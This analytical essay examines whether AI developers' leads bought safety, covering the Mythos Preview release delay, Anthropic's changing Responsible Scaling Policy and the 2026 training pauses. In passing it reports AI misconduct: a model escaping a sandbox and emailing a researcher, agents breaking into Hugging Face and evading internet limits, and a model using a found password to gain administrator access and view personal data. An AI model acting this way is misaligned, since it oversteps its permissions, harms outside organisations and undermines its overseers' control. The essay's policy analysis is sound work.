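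Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, so it held Claude back for most of a year. During that time it published research on making AI assistants harmless, including Constitutional AI (December 2022), a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. Other developers could read and copy this work. It isn't clear that the delay was necessary for this, since Anthropic could have released Claude and still published the same research.

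OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed this rush of competition, but it didn't prevent it. If Claude had come out in June 2022 and had the same effect as ChatGPT, the rush would have begun about five months earlier. By Amodei's later account, alignment researchers could have done little with those months. OpenAI benefited most clearly, becoming the company that most people associated with chatbots.

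### GPT-4 from August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI had a much larger lead with GPT-4, about 18 months. It released the model roughly two-fifths of the way through that lead, with almost a year left, though it couldn't have known in advance how much time was left.

OpenAI said at the launch that it had spent six months making the model safer. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to make GPT-4 behave badly, and OpenAI used what they found to train it further. On OpenAI's internal tests, the finished model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content. We can't tell from that figure how much the six months achieved, because it doesn't compare the finished model with GPT-4 as it was in August.

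OpenAI undid some of its caution by releasing ChatGPT, which used an older model and started the rush, while it was holding GPT-4 back. Then in February 2023, about six months after GPT-4's training ended and five weeks before its official release, OpenAI's partner Microsoft put the model into its Bing search engine, where the chatbot insulted and threatened some users. The public therefore first used GPT-4 in a worse version than OpenAI's own.

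Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch might speed up the field, according to the model's system card (a document on its risks and testing). They predicted that delaying another six months would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI went ahead with the release in March, on the same day that Anthropic released Claude. GPT-4's users probably gained from the wait before its release, but there is little sign that the wait made anyone else's models safer.

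### What Anthropic had in February 2026

Amodei wrote in a post on X on 21 October that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June (quoted in Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). He wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

Anthropic delayed Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. By the announcement on 7 April, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine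 just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to create a way to take complete control of a computer.

How far ahead this put Anthropic depends on the test. In general ability, the lead was probably small. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* describes a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, who put Anthropic's internal scores on Epoch AI's scale. Naam concluded that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the calculation means much.

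Mythos Preview was clearly better at hacking than any other model AISI had tested. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, involves an industrial control system. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

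| Model | AISI's report | The Last Ones finished | Cooling Tower finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

By May, OpenAI had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, though ten attempts are too few to establish this precisely. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, a range that includes 60%.

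But the two models also performed similarly on other tests. AISI has six tasks that it estimates would each take an expert more than eight hours. With a tight limit on how much text each model could process, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, a public benchmark, and treats this as the best evidence against a large jump in hacking ability.

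OpenAI had publicly released GPT-5.5, a similar model, in April, only two or three months after Anthropic's first Mythos-class model. The actual gap was smaller, since OpenAI must have finished GPT-5.5 some time before releasing it. Within about a week of the Mythos announcement, Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was already describing a large new base model nicknamed Spud.

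On this evidence, Anthropic's four-month delay outlasted the lead that the first version gave it over OpenAI. Its lead over Chinese developers lasted longer than its lead over OpenAI. Constantin notes that in October Anthropic said GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model and six months after it announced one.

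### Four months of restricted use

At first, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview only with some partners, who were using it several weeks before the announcement. On 7 April it opened Project Glasswing, which let organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

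Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so Anthropic was giving two competitors early use of a model it considered too dangerous to sell. This was sensible if the aim was to protect the software that most people use, but outsiders who wanted the same help had to wait for Anthropic to choose them. Big Technology asked who gains when a handful of companies that already dominate the industry get access to the most capable models.

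The restrictions also failed at least once. An unauthorized group got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also predicts that many other AI companies will have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. OpenAI already had one by AISI's main measure, though Anthropic may have been right about the other companies.

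Anthropic spent the other part of the delay on safeguards that detect and block dangerous requests. It planned to introduce new safeguards with a less capable Opus model and improve them there before using them on Mythos. On 2 June, it wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that it had not yet built and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had built. The general release followed about a week later. Amodei says stronger safeguards were in place by then, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether Anthropic finished the work very quickly or settled for less than it had described.

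Soon after the release, the US government issued an export control directive suspending all access to the new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic didn't choose this interruption, so any losses it caused the company shouldn't count as a sacrifice for safety.

### What defenders repaired

Nearly all the figures on repairs come from Anthropic. The most detailed are from 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement. In the table, "serious" flaws are those of high or critical severity.

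| Stage | All flaws | Serious flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic and about 50 partners | – | More than 10,000 |
| Found in Anthropic's scan of open-source software, as rated by Mythos Preview | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 1,094 |
| Reported to open-source maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 75 |

The total of more than 10,000 comes from Anthropic's update of that date, and *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026) quotes the update's results for open-source software. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* gives the confirmed numbers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the counts of reported and repaired flaws to an open-source security mailing list. The 1,596 reports concerned 281 projects. Longform.social lists the counts of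 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported and maintainers had repaired.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calculates that maintainers had repaired about 6% of the reported flaws and less than 1% of all those found. The first percentage is a fair comparison, but the second unfairly compares 97 repairs in open-source projects that Anthropic had contacted with a total of more than 10,000 flaws, which includes flaws that companies found in their own software. Those companies may have repaired many of these without telling Anthropic. According to a summary by CEO Interviews, Amodei said in an interview that Mythos had found 271 new flaws in the Firefox browser and thousands inside private companies.

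Maintainers seem to have dealt with the worst flaws first. They had repaired 14% of the serious ones that Anthropic reported and about 2% of the others. Still, they made 97 repairs in the 45 days after the announcement, or about two a day, and at that rate the remaining 1,499 would take nearly two years. The rate probably rose later, since many of the reports were only weeks old in May. But maintainers were short of people rather than AI. Several told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, partly because they were receiving so many poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

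The pace of repairs limits how much safety a lead can provide. Mythos Preview could find flaws much faster than maintainers could check and fix them, so most of the open-source repairs Anthropic knew were needed had not been made when GPT-5.5 reached a similar level. Anthropic seems to have recognized the problem, since it said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them, and getting the fixes to users.

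The programme did benefit people who had nothing to do with Anthropic, because the repairs made everyone who uses OpenBSD or FFmpeg safer. Anthropic's figures are self-reported, but outsiders can check many of the repairs. By 22 May, 88 of the 97 had an entry in one of two public lists of security flaws.

### Was it caution, capacity or marketing?

Sceptics have suggested two other explanations for the delay. One, which Big Technology raised in April, is that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to offer such a large model to everybody and used the danger as a cover story. There is some reason to take this seriously. CEO Interviews reports Amodei saying that Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 and that the company hadn't planned for this growth. Mythos Preview was also due to cost $25 per million tokens (word fragments) it reads and $125 per million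 it writes after the free preview, which suggests that it was expensive to run.

A shortage of computing power could explain why Anthropic limited how much people used the model, but not why it limited who could use it. A company that was only rationing a scarce product could have charged more or kept a waiting list. Anthropic instead chose organizations that maintain important software, required the 150 later ones to meet its security standards, and gave much of the use away. The $100 million in free use is presumably valued at Anthropic's prices and may have cost the company far less to provide, but Anthropic could have sold some of that capacity. Both explanations may be partly true. If the model was scarce anyway, Anthropic gave up less by holding it back than Amodei's post implies.

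The other explanation is marketing, since calling a model too dangerous to sell suggests that it is very good. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI said much the same about GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei led the research team that built it, and that Anthropic issued each of its 2026 warnings around the time of a product launch or financing event. The blogger admits that he can't prove the timing was deliberate.

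The dates are weaker evidence than they look. If a company releases a model about every seven weeks, as Anthropic and OpenAI have recently done, a random day has roughly a 40% chance of falling within ten days of a launch. Counting financing events as well makes a coincidence even more likely. The warning about Mythos was also its announcement, so the two could hardly have come at different times.

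Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, admits that in April he was taking Anthropic's word for the danger. He thought a false claim would quickly backfire, since Anthropic had publicly identified many real flaws and had persuaded the biggest technology and security companies to take part. AISI's tests then provided independent support. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network. The tests don't show that it could break into a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

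Epoch AI describes a better sceptical argument, made by people who note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its launch caused no disaster. If they are right, Anthropic may have overestimated the danger of releasing its own model. The absence of a disaster is weak evidence, since attackers need time to prepare, victims often discover a break-in late, and some defenders had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before GPT-5.5 came out. Yet the argument weakens the case for the last part of the delay, because keeping Mythos Preview from people protected the world less once they could get a similar model from OpenAI.

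Motives matter here mainly for predicting what Anthropic will do next time, since a company that held a model back partly because it had to might not do so when it has a choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the decisions Amodei listed in October, including the Mythos delay, cost the company substantially. He doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but he believes that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did, in ways the public couldn't see.

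### Development continued during the delay

Amodei's "model lead" could mean a commercial lead or a technical one. By delaying, Anthropic gave up most of the time in which it could have been the only company selling a model this good, but not necessarily any of its technical lead. OpenAI was already working on its next model and would probably have finished it at about the same time whether or not Anthropic sold Mythos. Followers that learn by distillation may even have lost time, because they couldn't collect answers from Mythos.

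Anthropic also kept improving the model. In May, when no version was yet available to the public, the newer version did better than the first on both of AISI's simulations. Anthropic could also use Mythos for its own research, though Mowshowitz noted in April that any speed-up would take a few months to show. Delaying a release therefore doesn't hold back the frontier, and it can widen the developer's private lead.

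Delaying only the release was reasonable if the main danger was that customers would misuse the model. It protects much less against a model that pursues its own aims, which could do damage inside the company. For example, a delay would not have prevented an incident recounted by Big Technology, in which Mythos escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and a researcher found out when the model emailed him.

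If Anthropic had released Mythos in February, attackers would have had it two or three months before GPT-5.5, but so would every defender, including those Anthropic didn't choose. Some of the flaws that Mythos found would have come to light anyway once people had GPT-5.5. The benefit of the delay is any harm from attacks that it prevented in those months, plus the repairs that defenders made earlier because they had a head start, and there is no good estimate of either.

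Even so, of the three cases, Mythos best supports the claim that a lead can help the whole field. A repaired flaw stays repaired whichever company's model an attacker uses. When GLM-5.3 caught up in October, people who had installed the repairs had some protection against it, whether or not Z.ai had adopted any of Anthropic's safety methods. It is harder to see how a leader could do the same for other dangers, since no software update would protect people against a biological weapon or against another company's AI escaping its control.

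## Delay rules and pauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic decided to hold back Mythos Preview only after it had built the model. A developer could instead promise in advance to use its lead to delay, by publishing a rule for when it will do so. Outsiders could then hold the developer to the rule, and the developer would find it harder to use the extra months to get further ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that depend on what their competitors do. But these rules require little delay when leads are short, and the pauses of 2026 seem to have had other causes.

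### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model at each level would need. ASL-3, for instance, is for models that could greatly help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* described the policy in 2024 as a pledge not to release AI above certain capability levels without strong enough safeguards.

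The policy seems to have led to at least one short delay. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying to release their own models, and Amodei was about to close a large funding round, but he told the team to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, the team decided the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. A developer with almost any lead could wait a week without losing it, so we can't tell from this case what Anthropic would have done if the rule had required a long pause.

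Anthropic changed a more demanding promise before having to fulfill it. In 2023, the company said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards but had not publicly defined ASL-4. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that the new version included the capabilities that would require ASL-4.

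The promise to pause also had exceptions from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, traces how they grew. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

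Before Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, it started with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Under version 3.0, as Williams and Freund explain, it starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic has a significant lead, an appendix requires it to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has that lead.

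This is almost exactly what Carlsmith means by burning a lead. The clause requires nothing more, because once competitors have caught up, Anthropic may continue even if it hasn't solved the problem.

Anthropic did keep some unconditional promises, mainly to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguards that are more effective and cost about the same. But Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't keep its unconditional promises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists further changes to the policy, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, but it doesn't list any change to the lead condition.

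### OpenAI's two clauses

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. If every developer behind a careful leader made and kept such a promise, the leader would have much more time, because nobody would be trying to catch up. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to AGI, and it has so far continued to compete with Anthropic.

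In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

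| Rule | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A careful competitor is close to building AGI first | Stops competing and helps |
| Anthropic's RSP, first version (2023) | A reckless actor is about to cause a catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic's RSP, second version (2024) | A competitor reaches a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards |
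| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements |
| Anthropic's RSP, version 3.0 (2026) | Anthropic has a significant lead | Delays until it has contained the risk or used up the lead |

Suppose two developers both adopt Anthropic's 2026 rule. At most one of them can have a significant lead, so at most one has to wait, and only until the other catches up. If the leader is two months ahead, the rule holds back the frontier for about two months, after which neither has to delay.

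A rule requiring each company to match its competitor's safeguards could achieve more, because if either company adopted strong safeguards, the other would have to follow. But the rule doesn't make either company go first, so both could keep weak safeguards without breaking it. As in Carlsmith's example with two countries, the situation is stable whether both sides are cautious or both rush.

### Why Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise

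According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it didn't make sense for the company to make commitments on its own "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic warns in the policy that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would decide how fast the field moved, and the careful ones would no longer be able to study safety properly.

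Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop development for years, so its staff were under great pressure to find that the model hadn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure himself.

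Karnofsky also describes a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't yet convince anyone else that they are dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in this situation would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire people.

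Finally, he doubts that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, so a promise to pause wouldn't get much in return. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

The argument that careless competitors will set the pace is a good one against long pauses but much weaker against short ones. A company that is three months ahead and pauses for six weeks is still ahead when it resumes. A company that is level with its rivals falls six weeks behind, which is less than the recent gap between its own releases. Both companies can still do safety research.

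A pause can also influence people outside the company. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled that the company took the risks seriously, and might have led governments to act. They don't expect the same response to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway. But they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

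Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance. But he thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and so made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other in future agreements. If he is right, Anthropic weakened the coordination it says it needs before it can be more careful.

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with regular Risk Reports and a list of nonbinding safety goals. The company says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it achieved one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months early. Work like this doesn't require a lead or a delay, but it may not be enough when a model is more dangerous than the safeguards can handle.

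### When the lead condition applies

Companies hold the top place for less than three months on average, so Anthropic will rarely have to delay for long under this rule. If "significant" means six months, no American developer has had a significant public lead over the others since early 2024. If it means one month, the clause could apply several times a year, but each delay would last only about a month.

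Tech Trenches made a similar complaint in June 2026 about another Anthropic pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same. The blogger said Anthropic would never have to keep it, because at least one rival would always refuse. The lead condition is better in this respect, since Anthropic can meet it without anyone's agreement.

Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a lead. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* says the company's pauses no longer apply if it believes it isn't ahead. Karnofsky himself says it is very hard to know how capable competitors' unreleased models are, or how well competitors protect them, so the company could often honestly argue either way. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a motive to decide that its models weren't dangerous, which the new policy has partly replaced with a motive to decide that its lead isn't significant.

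Anthropic went beyond its new rule when it held back Mythos, which is the best example of a developer giving up part of a lead. It built its first models of that class in the month it published version 3.0 of the policy, but it held Mythos back because of its hacking ability, and Williams and Freund note that the new policy no longer mentions cyber operations. Anthropic delayed only the release, however, and continued development. If the danger had been one that the policy covered, the rule would have required it to delay development too.

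### The pauses of 2026

Both companies then slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026.

| Developer | What it stopped or limited | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments and some hacking tests | Several weeks |
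| OpenAI, September | Other training and tool use by its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date |
| Anthropic, autumn | Pretraining of its next base model | At least 6 weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model for capability research | 14 days per model |

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that after the attack, OpenAI paused for two weeks in August the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, that prepares its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

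In September, OpenAI paused more of its work. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

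KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists, under 28 September, OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behaviour. A month later, Mowshowitz was already waiting for GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least one outsider didn't expect OpenAI to stop for long.

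Anthropic's August pause also followed incidents. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes four cases from the company's prospectus in which models reached real computer systems during hacking tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic and an outside partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, an early version of a model kept trying to complete an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organization's system. The model then changed settings and looked at someone's personal data. Anthropic suspended some of its hacking tests and paused the riskier environments it used for reinforcement learning.

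The six-week delay of pretraining was different, because Amodei said no incident had caused it. The Associated Press reports that he also said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale capability research, which Amodei expected to make up for part of the delay but by no means all of it.

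Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Tech Trenches describes the pause more narrowly, as a hold on some newer models until the company improves its safeguards against misuse.

### How much work moved to safety

*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus. The group of more than 100 is therefore only about 2% of the staff, though presumably a larger share of the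 people who can do this work.

Less information is available about computing power. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* that Anthropic said 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. This was before the delay, and Anthropic hasn't given a comparable figure for the period since. The 6% is close to the 5% in Gan's model, but Gan's figure is a share of all computing power, including what customers use, so Anthropic's share on that basis would be lower.

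Much of the work during the delay concerns security. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and it set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also plans to replace software from other companies with its own. These measures make model theft less likely, which helps the whole field if the thief would have used the model dangerously, but they do little to make a competitor's own models safer.

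The 14-day rule probably slows Anthropic's research very little. METR believed that help from AI explained much of the doubling in the company's pace over the past year. If new models explain the whole doubling, and a better one arrives every 51 days, the recent average between releases, then each model makes research about 10% faster. Working with the previous model for another 14 days would set research back about a day and a half per model, or ten days a year. If a single model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be about a week.

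The rule may help more by giving safety researchers a head start. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt, so researchers in those areas can use the new model two weeks before capability researchers can. Using a new model this way is part of the argument for a careful leader, although two weeks is a short time to find a serious fault.

### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month. The prospectus is better evidence for the delay than Amodei's essay because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It was also filed five weeks before the essay, so Anthropic didn't invent the delay for the essay. Outsiders still can't check the dates of the delay, or tell how much of that time Anthropic would have needed anyway.

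The prospectus gave investors only one reason for the delay, protection against theft, and the essay added alignment. The two accounts are compatible, but security was also in the company's commercial interest. In February, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to meet a standard that would protect its weights from theft by governments, and instead recommended that standard for the whole industry. The delay suggests that the company still considered security important enough to justify waiting.

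Customers saw few signs of a slowdown. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and updated Fable and Mythos on 9 November. In the draft prospectus, quoted by Wang and Soni, the company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". The draft did not include a figure for the company's spending on safety research.

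Outside evaluators could check more than the public can. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to estimate Anthropic's pace, so it could presumably also confirm whether a training run had started or whether researchers were following the 14-day rule. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators access like that of employees. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are giving less, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Even with full access, evaluators would find the 14-day rule hard to check, because the same experiment can serve both safety and capability research, and Anthropic decides how to classify it.

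### Other reasons to pause

A lead may have made some of these pauses easier. In late October, Mowshowitz thought Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI released its next ones. But according to Amodei, Anthropic delayed pretraining even though its American competitors were close behind. Version 3.0 would probably not have required a delay in that situation.

Incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses much better than its competitive position does. It paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and again after further unauthorized behaviour. These events would have given it a reason to stop even if it had been in third place. Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other companies during tests, so the problem wasn't limited to the leading developers.

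Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that expects this has a commercial reason to prevent its own models from causing an incident. But because its competitors would share the cost of the new rules, it may still take fewer precautions than would be best for the industry.

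Investors don't seem to have reacted badly to Anthropic's caution. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. According to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that pauses could reduce revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Mowshowitz also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. A company that believes this will find it much harder to extend a 14-day wait to several months.

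If incidents, security and expected regulation were the main causes, a company in second place would have had most of the same reasons to pause. That weakens the case for being ahead, but relying on incidents to prompt caution is risky. OpenAI's August pauses came after its agents had broken into another company, and a first incident with a more dangerous system might do far more damage. A developer with a lead could in principle stop earlier, when it finds a danger in its own tests, but neither company's published rules would reliably make it do so.

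## How rivals have reacted to a competitor's lead

A careful company's lead can make the field less safe if it causes rivals to race to catch up. The field becomes less safe in this way only if rivals speed up their capability work, they do so because of the lead, and their safety work doesn't keep pace. Each of these could happen without the next, though critics often treat them as one event. For example, a follower that doubled both its capability work and its safety work would be racing without lowering its ratio of safety work to capability work.

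Rivals have certainly hurried at times, but there is much less evidence that a careful company's lead was the reason. The evidence on the rivals' safety work is mixed.

### Two code reds

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and moved staff to AI products. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to present more than 20 new products that year, speed up their fairness and ethics reviews, and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. The Times later reported that two Google reviewers had tried to stop the launch of the company's chatbot, Bard, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google opened Bard to the public in March anyway.

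OpenAI's Charter had warned about a race with no time for precautions, and OpenAI's success does seem to have made Google less careful. But the reviews mostly concerned false or offensive answers, not catastrophes, and Google was reacting to a popular product that threatened its search business rather than to a lead in capability. It already had comparable chatbot technology, LaMDA, which it had kept mostly in-house. A private lead might have provoked no reaction, because customers can't see it.

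Three years later, the two companies' positions were reversed. Google's Gemini 3 had beaten GPT-5 on important benchmarks and the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users when Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. Artificial Ignorance's *OpenAI's Code Red* says the company introduced daily calls, temporarily moved staff to ChatGPT, and put off advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse. Those projects were all commercial, so OpenAI may have sped up ChatGPT mainly by delaying other products. In the same week, Google released a more powerful version of its model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, after delaying it for safety evaluations, so the company that was ahead had apparently used a little of its time for testing.

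OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks after its code red. No company can train a large model that quickly, so the code red can only have affected the last stages, such as final adjustments, testing and the release date. A company can respond to a rival over a year or two by hiring people and buying chips, but in the first few weeks it can shorten little except testing.

### After Mythos Preview

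The code reds involved OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is a more relevant test of the case for a careful leader, but it is hard to find a reaction that Mythos clearly caused. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month, but must have done most of the training before the announcement.

Google had more time to respond, but Gemini 4 Argon may not have been a reaction to Mythos. Google unveiled Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, on 30 September, almost six months after Mythos. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* described the company as having fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, presented Argon as a chance to catch up. However, Google would have built a successor to Gemini 3 anyway, and a long-awaited model probably wasn't rushed. Argon's training data ends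 in March 2026, which suggests that Google was preparing the model before Anthropic announced Mythos.

Meta and xAI were further behind. By late October, their recent models scored 50 and 34 on Artificial Analysis' index, while Google's best scored 59, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Neither company has given up, though a follower this far behind might do so in the simplest patent-race models.

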